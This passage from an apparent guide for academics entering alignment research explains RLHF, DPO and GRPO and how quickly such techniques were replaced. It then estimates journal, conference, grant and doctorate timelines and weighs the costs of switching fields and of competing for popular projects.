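2. People rank several answers to the same request, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

By itself, step 3 would train the language model to produce whatever odd text the reward model overrates. To prevent this, the developer subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point.

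The algorithm in step 3 was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues had published in 2017 for simulated robots and video games. PPO limits how much credit the model can gain from changing the probability of an answer in one update, which prevents sudden large changes to the model. It needs a lot of memory because the usual set-up holds four models at once: the one being trained, a frozen copy of the original, the reward model, and a "critic" that estimates how much reward to expect. Comparing the actual reward with this estimate shows whether a high reward came from a good answer or an easy question.

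People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT in November 2022, and Meta used it for Llama 2 in July 2023.

### Direct preference optimisation

In May 2023 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model was unnecessary if the goal was to fit a fixed set of human comparisons. Their argument starts from the objective in step 3, reward minus penalty, whose best solution has an exact mathematical form. That form can be turned around to express the reward in terms of the language model itself:

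r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

Here x is the request, y an answer, π the model in training, π₀ the frozen original, and β the strength of the penalty. The last term is the same for any two answers to one request, so it cancels when they are compared. If y⁺ is the answer people preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected, the training loss becomes

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

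where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Minimising this loss raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model or critic, and the model does not have to write new answers during training. A university group could run it on modest hardware.

Researchers at Hugging Face used DPO for their Zephyr chat model in October 2023. Meta listed DPO among the techniques behind Llama 3 in April 2024. In its full paper that July, Meta reported that DPO needed less computing than PPO and performed better on following instructions.

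### GRPO and checkable answers

DPO uses fewer resources, but a model that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons gets no feedback on its own new attempts. In mathematics and programming, this feedback is easy to provide because a program can check a final answer against the known solution, or run the code against tests, without a human judge or reward model.

Shao, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024. It keeps PPO's limit on each update but drops the critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's reward is compared with the rest of the group:

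Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model answers a question four times and gets two right. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

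Alibaba's Qwen2.5, described in December 2024, used both DPO and GRPO. GRPO became famous the next month with DeepSeek-R1, whose paper later appeared in *Nature*. One version of the model was trained from a base model using GRPO with automatically checked rewards, which raised its score on a hard school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Corrections came within weeks. If all four answers in the example are right, each score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. DAPO, published by ByteDance and Tsinghua University in March 2025, discards such questions and draws new ones. The same month, Liu, Chen and colleagues showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. They also found that GRPO's averaging over an answer's length favours long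 wrong answers. They removed both the division and the averaging.

In June 2025 MiniMax introduced CISPO, which limits the weight given to each token but still lets every token contribute to learning. In July the Qwen team introduced GSPO, which applies the limit to whole answers instead of single tokens, because GRPO had been unstable on some of the team's large models. In October Khatri, Madaan and colleagues compared several of these methods in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* and chose CISPO for their recipe. GRPO nevertheless remained in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to train the open-model versions of their natural language autoencoders, which they published in May 2026.

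### The months against a four-year doctorate

In the table, adoption means that a large group other than the inventors built a major model or research programme on the technique. Replacement follows the independent-use rule given earlier. The last column gives the older technique's age at a later documented use, so it is a minimum for how long the technique stayed in use.

| Technique | First paper | Adoption | First serious replacement | Months to adoption | Months to replacement | Still in use at |
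|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs for language models | September 2023 | April 2024, Google DeepMind | March 2025, linear probes | 7 | 18 | 33 months |
| RLHF with PPO | March 2022 | July 2023, Llama 2 | October 2023, DPO in Zephyr | 16 | 19 | 37 months |
| DPO | May 2023 | April 2024, Llama 3 | December 2024, GRPO in Qwen2.5 | 11 | 19 | 30 months |
| GRPO | February 2024 | December 2024, Qwen2.5 | October 2025, CISPO | 10 | 20 | 27 months |

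PPO and DPO were both still in use in 2025. ByteDance's VAPO, from April, is a version of PPO that brought back the critic, and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, from November, used DPO.

A student who began a four-year doctorate by taking up any of these techniques on the day of its first paper would have met a serious replacement in the second year. Few students start that early, and one who waited for a large outside group to adopt the technique would have had three to eleven months before the replacement arrived. However, none of the four techniques disappeared at that point, and the last column suggests that a thesis using an older one would still have had readers in its third year.

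The 18- and 20-month figures are close partly because of which events were counted. If PPO's replacement is dated from Meta's July 2024 paper, it took 28 months. If SAEs date from the interim report of December 2022, they lasted 27 months before the DeepMind result. Linear probes replaced SAEs only for finding things researchers can already label. For discovery, the natural language autoencoder arrived after 32 months, and no independent group has yet adopted it in place of SAEs. These dates support only a rough range of about one and a half to two and a half years.

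### Variants change faster than ideas

Older techniques often replaced newer ones. Alain and Bengio described linear probes for neural networks in 2016, seven years before the SAE papers. Dictionary learning, which looks for a set of parts so that each piece of data can be rebuilt from a few of them, goes back at least to Olshausen and Field's 1996 work on images, and Bricken and colleagues say that their decomposition is not new. The natural language autoencoder has no dictionary, but like an SAE, it is trained to rebuild an activation from a restricted description.

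Post-training also builds on older methods. PPO, GRPO and CISPO are policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely in proportion to how well it turned out. Williams published the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argued that much of PPO was unnecessary for language models and that simpler variants of REINFORCE did better. DPO starts from the same objective but doesn't use reinforcement learning.

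A student who understood why a policy gradient is noisy and how a critic reduces that noise could therefore have followed each change in a few weeks, while one who knew only how to run one software package would have had to start again. Researchers also move between techniques. For example, Subhash Kantamneni was first author on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and is one of the lead authors on the natural language autoencoder paper.

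This comparison makes ideas look more durable than they are, though. "Policy gradient" covers so many algorithms that it could hardly go out of use, whereas "GRPO" names a single recipe that one changed line can make obsolete. The ideas behind current methods are also easy to trace, while those that led nowhere are easily forgotten. For example, Anthropic's researchers had hoped to build models without superposition, which would not need untangling afterwards. Bricken and colleagues worked on this for a considerable time and concluded that it could not work, because a language model can do better by letting one neuron represent several things even when superposition is impossible. The hope of enumerative safety has also faded, since Google DeepMind now regards near-complete reverse engineering as far out of reach. A thesis that depended on either hope would have suffered more than one that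 used the previous year's SAE.

The two histories make it plausible that named variants are replaced faster than the ideas behind them, but they cannot establish a rate. Both histories are well known because so much changed in them, and methods in a quieter part of alignment research might last much longer. The three post-training intervals are also not independent, because the arrival of one algorithm counts as the replacement of another. Measuring the rate would require a sample of techniques chosen before anyone knew how long they would last, including those that never caught on.

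## Working out how long publication, a grant and a doctorate take

For each of the four techniques in the previous section, a serious replacement appeared 18 to 20 months after the first paper. To compare a project with those figures, a supervisor needs to know how long it takes to get from an idea to a result, which may include a grant decision or much of a doctorate, and how long it takes to get from the result to formal publication. Journals and conferences publish many figures for the time to publication, but these often measure different things.

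### First decision, acceptance and publication

A submitted article first goes to an editor, who may reject it without consulting reviewers (a desk rejection). If the editor sends it out for review, the authors then get a first decision, usually a rejection or an invitation to revise. Acceptance often takes at least one round of revision. The publisher then edits and typesets the article before it appears online.

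The American Sociological Association's table for 2025 reports these stages separately. The association's leading journal, the *American Sociological Review*, received 631 new manuscripts that year. Editors rejected 337 of them without review, after an average of 1.2 weeks. Decisions on the 294 sent to reviewers took an average of 13.2 weeks. The average for all new manuscripts, 6.8 weeks, is a poor guide to either group.

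Only four of the 294 manuscripts received any form of acceptance in the first round. Another 52 received a "revise and resubmit" decision, after 14.4 weeks. When a revised manuscript was accepted subject to minor changes, that decision took another 11.2 weeks. A final check took about two weeks, and production averaged 3.8 months. These stages add up to about ten months, excluding the authors' own work. If revision takes three months, the article appears about 13 months after first submission.

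Phillips and Horn's *Review and Publication Times Across Journals Publishing on Health Policy* examined 57 journals and found that nine reported no times. Many others did not make clear whether their "time to first decision" included peer review. The median time to first decision was three days at highly selective journals and 13 days at less selective ones. Three days is too short for proper peer review, so most of those decisions must be desk rejections. The full process took between 5.6 and 11.9 months.

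The publishing analyst Christos Petrou considers time to first decision misleading for the same reason, because a journal that rejects most papers without peer review appears faster than it is. He also excludes one group of journals that count from the day authors return a revision. An author can spot this practice by comparing a journal's "received" dates with the preprint dates of the same articles.

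### Journal times by field

The largest sample comes from biomedicine. Alvarez-Ponce, Batz and Ramirez Torres (2026), in *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review*, analysed 7,758,839 articles from 8,860 journals in PubMed. Median times from submission to acceptance ranged from 90 to 118 days, depending on the authors' gender, and changed little between 2003 and 2024.

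Median times were 7.4% to 14.6% longer for articles by women than for articles by men. After adjustment for journal, article length and other factors, having a woman as first author added about three days, and having one as corresponding author added about four. Articles whose corresponding author worked in a low-income country took a median of 140 days, 44.3% longer than the rest.

Field and journal can matter much more. Using articles from 12 large publishers up to 2022, Petrou found that biochemists waited about two months for acceptance and economists about seven. Excluding MDPI, an unusually fast publisher, raises the biochemistry figure, but it stays under three months.

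Journals varied widely within each field. About 22% of biochemistry journals had a median above 120 days, while about 15% of economics journals had a median below 165 days. Prestige explained little of this variation. The most-cited 5% of biochemistry journals were about a month slower than the others, but in economics the most-cited 5% were faster.

According to authors' reports on the website SciRev, the first round of review alone takes an average of 13 weeks across all fields. In mathematics and computer science the average is 17 weeks, and 18% of first rounds last more than six months. The averages are undated, and authors who have had a bad experience may be more likely to report it.

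Single journals can give more exact figures, though from small samples. In Journal de l'École polytechnique's *Statistics for the papers submitted in 2024*, the average time to acceptance is nine months, and individual times range from two to 17 months. By August 2025 the journal had accepted 19 of the year's 106 submissions and was still evaluating 26. The average will probably rise because it does not yet include the slowest papers.

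In Cyberpsychology's *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025*, the median time to a first decision with reviews is 117 days, down from 153 a year earlier. Because the median can change by about five weeks in a year, a journal's latest figures are worth checking before planning around them.

| Field | Interval | Duration | Source and sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine and life sciences | Submission to acceptance | 90–118 days (medians) | Alvarez-Ponce and colleagues; 7.8 million articles, nearly all from 2003–2024 |
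| Biochemistry | Submission to acceptance | About 2 months | Petrou; 12 publishers, to 2022 |
| Economics | Submission to acceptance | About 7 months | Petrou; 12 publishers, to 2022 |
| Mathematics | Submission to acceptance | 9 months (mean) | Journal de l'École polytechnique; 19 papers submitted in 2024 |
| Health policy | Full process to publication | 5.6–11.9 months | Phillips and Horn; 57 journals, selected in November 2024 |
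| Sociology | Submission to first reviewed decision | 13.2 weeks (mean) | American Sociological Association; 294 manuscripts at one journal, 2025 |
| Psychology | Submission to first reviewed decision | 117 days (median) | Cyberpsychology; 99 manuscripts, 2025 |
| Mathematics and computer science | First review round | 17 weeks (mean) | SciRev; authors' reports, undated |
| Social sciences | First review round | 17 weeks (mean) | SciRev; authors' reports, undated |
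| Humanities | First review round | 16 weeks (mean) | SciRev; authors' reports, undated |

### Machine learning journals

An academic whose department counts only journal articles can still publish alignment research in a machine learning journal. JAIR (2026), the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, has unusually complete statistics. In 2025, papers that passed the editors' initial screening waited an average of 141 days for a decision, and JAIR accepted 20.9% of them at that point. If a paper needs major changes, JAIR rejects it and encourages the authors to resubmit. Revised papers waited another 109 days, and JAIR accepted 67.3% of them.

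JAIR gives the expected time to acceptance as 41.7 weeks, but this is the time for papers that go through two rounds of review, including six weeks for revision (141 + 42 + 109 = 292 days). By JAIR's percentages, about 37% of the papers it accepts are accepted in the first round, so the average for all accepted papers is about 34 weeks.

JAIR accepts 10.6% of all submissions, which implies that its editors turn away about four in five at the initial screening. They tend to reject papers that a conference has already rejected, unless the papers have improved substantially, so JAIR is unlikely to be a quick second chance for a newcomer. The editors also warn that thesis chapters usually need major rewriting.

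The published figures for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) are harder to reconcile. *Retrospectives from 20 Years of JMLR* (Pedregosa, Maharaj and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 187 days to the first round of reviews in 2021, excluding desk rejections, and an acceptance rate of 17%. JMLR's undated *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an average of around three months to a decision. Both could be right if the second figure includes desk rejections, or if reviewing has become faster since 2021. An author who expects to avoid a desk rejection should allow at least six months.

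*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is faster. The *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) gives a median of 97 days from submission to decision for conference-length papers and 113 days for longer ones. TMLR accepted 69% of the papers that were neither withdrawn nor desk-rejected. It reviews papers on a rolling basis, so authors can submit in almost any month.

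TMLR often misses its own targets. *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* (Robertson, 2026) collects the time stamps of 4,865 decided papers. TMLR's guidance implies a decision within five weeks of the third review, but the median wait was 45 days, and one in ten papers took more than 72. The rejection rate was close to 28% for both quick and slow decisions, so authors can infer almost nothing about the outcome from a long wait.

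### The months that earlier rejections take

All these acceptance times start when the authors submit to the journal that eventually accepts the article, so they exclude any months it spent at journals that rejected it earlier.

*What is wrong with MDPI* (2024) describes a paper that was accepted more than four years after its first submission. A leading IEEE journal rejected it in September 2019 after three months. A second journal rejected it after 12 months, a third rejected successive versions after six months, two months and one month, and a fourth rejected it after two months. Another IEEE journal accepted it in November 2023. The six rejections took 26 months of reviewing time, none of which would normally appear in the accepting journal's statistics.

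That is an extreme case. For ordinary planning, *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025), a simulation study of academic publishing, suggests adding three to six months for each rejection that sends a paper to another journal of similar standing. An economist who expects two rejections, then an acceptance that takes the typical seven months, would therefore allow 13 to 19 months.

### NeurIPS 2026

Conferences are easier to plan for because they announce their dates in advance. The NeurIPS *Call For Papers 2026* set the full-paper deadline for 6 May and the decision date for 24 September. The other dates in the table come from the NeurIPS calendar.

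| Date in 2026 | Stage | Days since submission |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Authors submit the full paper | 0 |
| 22 July | Authors receive the reviews | 77 |
| 24 September | Authors receive the decision | 141 |
| 6 November | Authors submit the final version | 184 |
| 6 December | The meeting opens in Sydney | 214 |

The first day in Sydney is an industry exhibition. The main conference starts on 8 December in Sydney and on 9 December at the parallel meetings in Atlanta and Paris.

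The wait before submission can be longer than the review. A team that finishes its experiments on 7 May has missed the NeurIPS deadline by a day and must wait a year for the next one. If results are equally likely to be ready at any time of year, the average wait for a single annual deadline is six months. Other large conferences have deadlines in other months, so a team willing to submit to any of them usually waits much less.

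### What resubmission adds

Most papers are not accepted the first time they are submitted. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, or 24.52%. Other leading conferences are similarly selective. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports 4,089 acceptances from 16,092 submissions, or about 25%.

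Let p be the chance of acceptance at each attempt, d the number of days from submission to decision, and g the number of days from a rejection to the next suitable deadline. A paper then collects (1 − p)/p rejections on average before a conference accepts it, and each one costs d + g days. The expected time from the first submission to acceptance is

E[T] = d + (d + g)(1 − p)/p

With the 2025 acceptance rate, the 2026 timetable and a gap of 30 days between a rejection and the next deadline, this gives

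141 + 171 × 3.08 = 667 days

or about 22 months. Authors who insist on NeurIPS lose a full year with every rejection, and their expected wait is 1,265 days, almost three and a half years.

A minority of papers need many attempts, and they raise the average. The table below shows the chance that a paper has been accepted by each decision date, again with a 30-day gap.

| Attempt | Days from first submission to decision | Chance of acceptance by then |
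|---|---|---|
| First | 141 | 25% |
| Second | 312 | 43% |
| Third | 483 | 57% |
| Fourth | 654 | 68% |

More than half of papers are accepted by the third attempt, about 16 months after the first submission. A conference that accepts a paper on the third attempt would record a review time of only 141 days.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which cannot be quite right because papers differ in quality. Suppose that half of all papers have a 40% chance at each attempt and the other half have a 9% chance. The acceptance rate for first submissions is still 24.5%, but the stronger papers take about 13 months on average and the weaker ones just over five years. Few authors would persist for that long, so many of the weaker papers would never appear at a conference.

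A rejection may also affect a paper's chances at the next conference. Authors can raise those chances by using the reviews to improve the paper, but some conferences publish the reviews of rejected papers, and a new reviewer may read them. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 28.4% of surveyed authors said they sometimes avoid conferences that publish these reviews. Some respondents said that they or a close collaborator had substantially revised a paper and then received word-for-word copies of its old reviews.

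Chance also affects whether a paper is accepted, which makes the assumption more reasonable than it first appears. The 2025 position paper *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* cites a paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2024 and that then won a best paper award at ICLR 2025, although its senior author said the key contributions had not changed significantly. The NeurIPS organisers acknowledge that growth has made their decisions noisier, partly because they have had to recruit less experienced reviewers and area chairs.

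A reasonable plan for a competent but unexceptional paper would therefore allow five months to acceptance in the best case and 16 in a middle case. It should also state how many rejections the authors will tolerate before sending the paper elsewhere. At TMLR's 2024 speed and acceptance rate, the same formula gives only about five months, including rejections. TMLR may receive different kinds of papers, though, so a NeurIPS author cannot assume a 69% chance of acceptance there.

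### Grants

Publication times start from a finished result, but many academics need a grant before they can produce one. The large public funders take six months to a year to decide on an application.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) aims to tell applicants within six months whether it will recommend funding, and its research grants typically last about three years. The main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the R01, usually starts no sooner than nine or ten months after the deadline for new applications and can last up to five years. A government shutdown or a late budget can delay either agency.

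The European Research Council (ERC) also gives grants of up to five years. The deadline for its 2025 Starting Grants, which are for early-career researchers, was 15 October 2024, and the results came out almost 11 months later, on 4 September 2025. The host university then had to sign the grant agreement. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together the British research councils, sets a separate timetable for each funding opportunity. Its project grants commonly run for three to five years.

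Funders that specifically support alignment research include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, through its Alignment Project, and the philanthropic organisations Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Schmidt Sciences. Their deadlines, decision times and maximum grant lengths can change from one call to the next, so an applicant should check the current call for the deadline, decision date, earliest start date and latest permitted end date. If the call gives no decision date, recent grantees can say how long they waited.

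These periods exclude the time spent writing the application. A lead applicant may also need university approval, letters from partners or a quotation for computing costs before the funder starts counting.

### What a grantee can change

A long grant is less of a problem if the researcher can replace an outdated technique along the way. US federal rules require a grantee to get approval before changing a project's scope or objectives, even when the budget stays the same. The rules don't specify when a change of method counts as a change of scope, and the two US agencies handle this differently.

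NSF encourages investigators to follow promising leads and adopt better approaches to the same objectives. They should report significant changes of method to their university, but they need NSF's approval only to change the objectives or the phenomena under study. NIH is more cautious. Its list of possible signs of a change in scope includes new specific aims and applying a new technology, such as a different type of laboratory test. An NIH grantee who wants to switch techniques should therefore ask the programme officer first.

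UKRI requires the university to consult it about any major change to the proposed research. ERC grants give the lead researcher considerable scientific freedom, but a substantial departure from the project description in the grant agreement may need a formal amendment. For the Alignment Project, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, the rules depend on the terms of the individual award. A grantee should agree in writing, before signing, how changes to the research will be handled.

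The wording of a grant's objective can determine how long it takes to change techniques. For example, a three-year NSF project might use sparse autoencoders to detect deception, and linear probes might turn out to work better. If the stated objective is to detect deception, the grantee can switch and tell the university in an email. If it is to improve sparse autoencoders, the grantee would need approval because the new work would no longer serve that objective, and getting it could take several months of correspondence.

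### Doctorates

Recent editions of the US Survey of Earned Doctorates, an annual census of new research doctorates, put the median time to a degree at a little under six years from the start of the doctoral programme and more than seven from the start of graduate school. The second figure includes any earlier master's degree and time away from study. The first is better for planning, because students usually choose their doctoral topic after entering the programme.

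In the UK, a UKRI studentship usually provides three and a half to four years of funding. Dutch universities commonly employ doctoral candidates on four-year contracts. Both figures are lengths of funding, and many students finish the thesis after the money has run out, so neither is directly comparable with the American median, which measures how long graduates took. American students also spend much of their first two years on courses and examinations.

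The age of a thesis topic at completion depends on when it was chosen. American students commonly defend a thesis proposal in the second or third year, which leaves about three to four years of work on the final topic. British applicants have often submitted a proposal before admission, but most British departments review progress around the end of the first year, which is a natural time to change direction. A Dutch candidate may be hired for a project that a supervisor described in a grant application a year or more earlier, so the topic is at least five years old by the end of a four-year contract.

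In machine learning, a doctoral thesis often consists of several papers, and the first may appear in the second year. A student can choose the technique for each paper separately if the department and the funder have approved a broad enough topic. A supervisor should therefore compare the life of a research question with the full length of a doctorate, and the life of a technique with the time to each paper.

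### Adding the stages together

Suppose a researcher applies for an ERC grant to study a new interpretability technique. The decision takes 11 months, signing the agreement and hiring someone takes another six, and getting the first result takes 12 more, so the result arrives 29 months after the application. If NeurIPS accepts the paper at the first attempt, it reaches the conference seven months later, at month 36. If the paper needs three attempts, it reaches a conference at about month 47.

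Formal publication accounts for about a fifth of the total in the first case and almost two-fifths in the second. The hiring and research periods are assumptions that would vary by project. But even if publication took no time, a technique that was new when the researcher applied would be 29 months old at the first result. All four techniques in the previous section had a serious replacement well before that age.

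A researcher who already has funding and a suitable team would get the same paper to the meeting in about 13 months, plus any wait for the deadline. This assumes six months of experiments and acceptance on the first submission.

The table brings together the main durations for planning. Its last column lists what each figure leaves out, which the planner must estimate separately.

| Stage | Route | Duration | Not included |
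|---|---|---|---|
| Idea to result | NSF grant | About 6 months to a decision, then typically 3 years | Writing the application, hiring |
| Idea to result | NIH R01 | 9–10 months to the earliest start, then up to 5 years | Writing the application, hiring |
| Idea to result | ERC Starting Grant | About 11 months to a decision, then up to 5 years | Writing the application, signing, hiring |
| Idea to result | US doctorate | A little under 6 years (median) | Earlier graduate study |
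| Idea to result | UKRI-funded doctorate | 3.5–4 years of funding | Unfunded writing-up time |
| Idea to result | Dutch doctorate | Usually a 4-year contract | Earlier grant application, late completion |
| Result to publication | Biomedical journal | 3–4 months to acceptance | Earlier rejections, production |
| Result to publication | Economics journal | About 7 months to acceptance | Earlier rejections, production |
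| Result to publication | *American Sociological Review* | About 13 months to appearance online, with 3 months for revision | Earlier rejections |
| Result to publication | JAIR | 20 weeks to acceptance in one round, 42 in two | Earlier rejections, production |
| Result to publication | TMLR | 97–113 days to a decision (medians) | Earlier rejections, final version |
| Result to publication | NeurIPS, first attempt | 141 days to a decision, 214 to the meeting | Wait for the deadline |
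| Result to publication | Conferences, third attempt | 483 days to a decision, about 556 to a meeting | Wait for the first deadline |

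## How the mismatch affects the projects newcomers choose

As in the ERC grant example, a new technique may replace the one a project uses before the project produces its first result. An academic considering alignment research can respond to this in several ways, including by staying out of the field. The table gives the main attraction and drawback of each.

| Choice | Main attraction | Main cost |
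|---|---|---|
| Use the newest technique | Many people want to read about it | Many competitors, and a replacement may arrive before the project ends |
| Study an older or open-weight model | Others can repeat the experiments if the parameters are available | Reviewers may ask whether newer models behave the same way |
| Build a benchmark | Others can use it to test later models | Months of preparation, and models may soon score too high |
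| Do theory or conceptual work | Needs little computing and no particular model | Developers may ignore it, or build systems that break its assumptions |
| Join a laboratory as a collaborator | Colleagues know which methods are already on the way out | Less control over the question, authorship and release |
| Stay out | Keeps the academic's standing in the original discipline | The newcomer contributes nothing to alignment for now |

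Newcomers who wait until others have adopted a new technique have little time to work on it before a replacement arrives, while those who start earlier must choose among new techniques before anyone knows which will catch on. Timing is also difficult for benchmark designers, who must guess how capable models will be when the benchmark is released.

Papers about an old model can find readers for longer than the model's age suggests, as papers about GPT-2 have. Such a model is better suited to studying how a mechanism works than to studying what current systems can do. Theoretical projects avoid the problem of access to models, but researchers can lose hope in a theoretical goal too, as they did with enumerative safety.

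A professor can combine several of these choices, for example by developing theory while a partner laboratory runs the experiments, or can put off entering the field for a year, co-supervise one student and then decide. A doctoral applicant usually has to commit to one topic. A student who joins a large collaboration should agree in advance which part of the work will count towards the thesis.

### The cost of changing fields

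An established academic who moves into alignment from another field may lose some influence whichever project they pick. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues analysed 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020 across all fields. They measured each paper's "pivot size" by comparing the journals it cited with those cited in the author's work over the previous three years, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. They counted a paper as high-impact if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year.

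Papers with larger pivots were less likely to be high-impact. Moving to a new broad field, such as from one of 22 top-level categories to another, raised the average pivot size from about 0.5 to 0.7. Hill and colleagues estimate from the general relationship between pivot size and impact that this increase lowers the chance of a high-impact paper by about two percentage points, a relative drop of roughly 40%.

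People who change fields may differ from those who stay, so the researchers also compared papers by the same person. They also studied retractions, which give people building on the retracted work a reason to move. They compared authors who had cited a paper before its retraction with similar authors who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. The 18,505 people who had cited a retracted paper at least twice moved further from their previous work, and the impact of their papers fell.

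Academics attracted to a new subject might do better than those driven out of an old one. COVID-19 provides a test, because it drew researchers from many fields in 2020. Their papers had about 1.5 more authors than usual for the field. Larger teams and new co-authors were associated with higher impact, but larger pivots were still associated with lower impact in both large and small teams. Joining an alignment laboratory may therefore help newcomers without removing the penalty for pivoting.

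The penalty appeared in about 94% of the 153 fields large enough to test. The three largest exceptions were small branches of computer science, while its larger branches showed the penalty. But citation databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal, which can make computer scientists appear to change direction when they haven't. Alignment researchers rely heavily on conferences and preprints, so the 40% figure may not apply to them.

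*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of an earlier version, suggests other explanations for the penalty, including changing journal preferences and rewards that arrive at different times. It also questions the use of journals instead of fields. The *Nature* supplement repeats the analysis with 154 field codes, and the penalty remains.

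The data include only researchers with at least five papers, so they provide little evidence about a student starting a first project. For a professor, they support choosing a project that uses existing expertise. A psychologist who studies how people detect lies could test whether users notice a model's lies while still drawing on a familiar literature. Training a new kind of sparse autoencoder would be much further from the psychologist's previous work.

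### Competition over popular projects

A newcomer who takes up a fashionable technique may also be scooped, meaning another team publishes the same result first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the consequences of being scooped in structural biology, where researchers determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, an archive that usually keeps it hidden for two to six months, until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore identify teams that had finished the same structure without seeing each other's data. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

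The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner, which gave it about 44% of the pair's total. Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who were much too pessimistic about what would happen if a competitor published first.

| Outcome | Biologists' average estimate | Measured figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
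| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

Being scooped reduced citations to inexperienced researchers' later work by 34%, compared with 16% for veterans. When a well-known laboratory beat a little-known one to publication, it received 65% of the pair's citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

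These figures are hard to apply to alignment. Two teams solving the structure of the same protein are looking for one right answer, while two teams studying deception in language models will probably use different models, prompts and measures, so a scooped alignment paper is easier to salvage. But a popular machine learning technique may attract many more competitors than a typical protein.

Some of the biologists learned they had been scooped while they were still working on their projects. They took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped later, partly because they added structures and did more analysis of what the protein does. This extra work reduced the damage from being scooped. An alignment researcher who spent that long rescuing a project might see the technique replaced in the meantime, so it would be safer to plan the extra analysis from the start.

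Competition can also lower research quality. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used characteristics known before each project began to predict how many citations a protein structure would attract. Compared with structures at the 10th percentile of predicted citations, those at the 90th were finished more than two months sooner and were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first, which suggests that competition, not just the difficulty of the proteins, was responsible.

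In a survey experiment from the same study, 309 structural biologists were asked to imagine that they had promising preliminary results. The expected time to submission was 11 months among those told that a rival was very likely to be working on a similar project, and 17 months among those told that this was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks. In a larger version with 8,237 respondents, competition again shortened the planned work in all ten fields surveyed, which included ecology, optics and social psychology, but not computing. Only about 8% of the people contacted completed the survey, and what they said they would do may differ from what they do.

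In structural biology, later teams repaired most of the lost quality by solving the same protein structures again, for about $120,000 each. Alignment researchers may have less reason to repeat a rushed experiment once its technique has fallen out of use. Faster publication would not necessarily solve this. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* describes a simulation in which rewarding whoever published first led researchers to use smaller samples. Its findings imply that quicker journal decisions could make the problem worse. In the simulation, giving more credit to the team that finished second reduced the problem.

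### Safe and risky questions

A project can be competitive without being original. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) studies how often researchers in biomedical chemistry choose unfamiliar questions. It uses about 6.5 million abstracts to build a network in which two chemicals are linked if they appear in the same article. An article could repeat a known link, add a new link between known chemicals or introduce a new chemical.

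From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links repeated earlier ones. This share changed little, although the number of chemicals in the literature grew about tenfold between 1980 and 2008. By the same standard, applying a popular interpretability technique to one more model would be a fairly conservative project, even if the technique were new.

Articles with only known links averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. A researcher deciding between them also has to consider the chance that the project will produce nothing publishable:

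expected citations = chance of publication × average citations if published

A project that tests a new link can therefore expect as many citations as a safe one if its chance of publication is at least 8.38/11.00, or 76%, of the safe project's chance. For a new chemical, the figure is 65%. Foster and colleagues think that risky projects' chances are lower than this, and conclude that the extra citations do not compensate for the risk. Their conclusion is plausible, but it depends on a guess about how often risky projects fail, because their data do not include unpublished projects.

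The formula also shows why a student and a professor may reasonably choose differently. Suppose a safe project has an 80% chance of publication, a project with a new link has a 61% chance, and both have an expected return of 6.7 citations. A student with time for only one project would nearly double the risk of finishing without a publication, from 20% to 39%, by choosing the one with the new link. A professor running four projects with new links would have only about a 2% chance that all of them failed.

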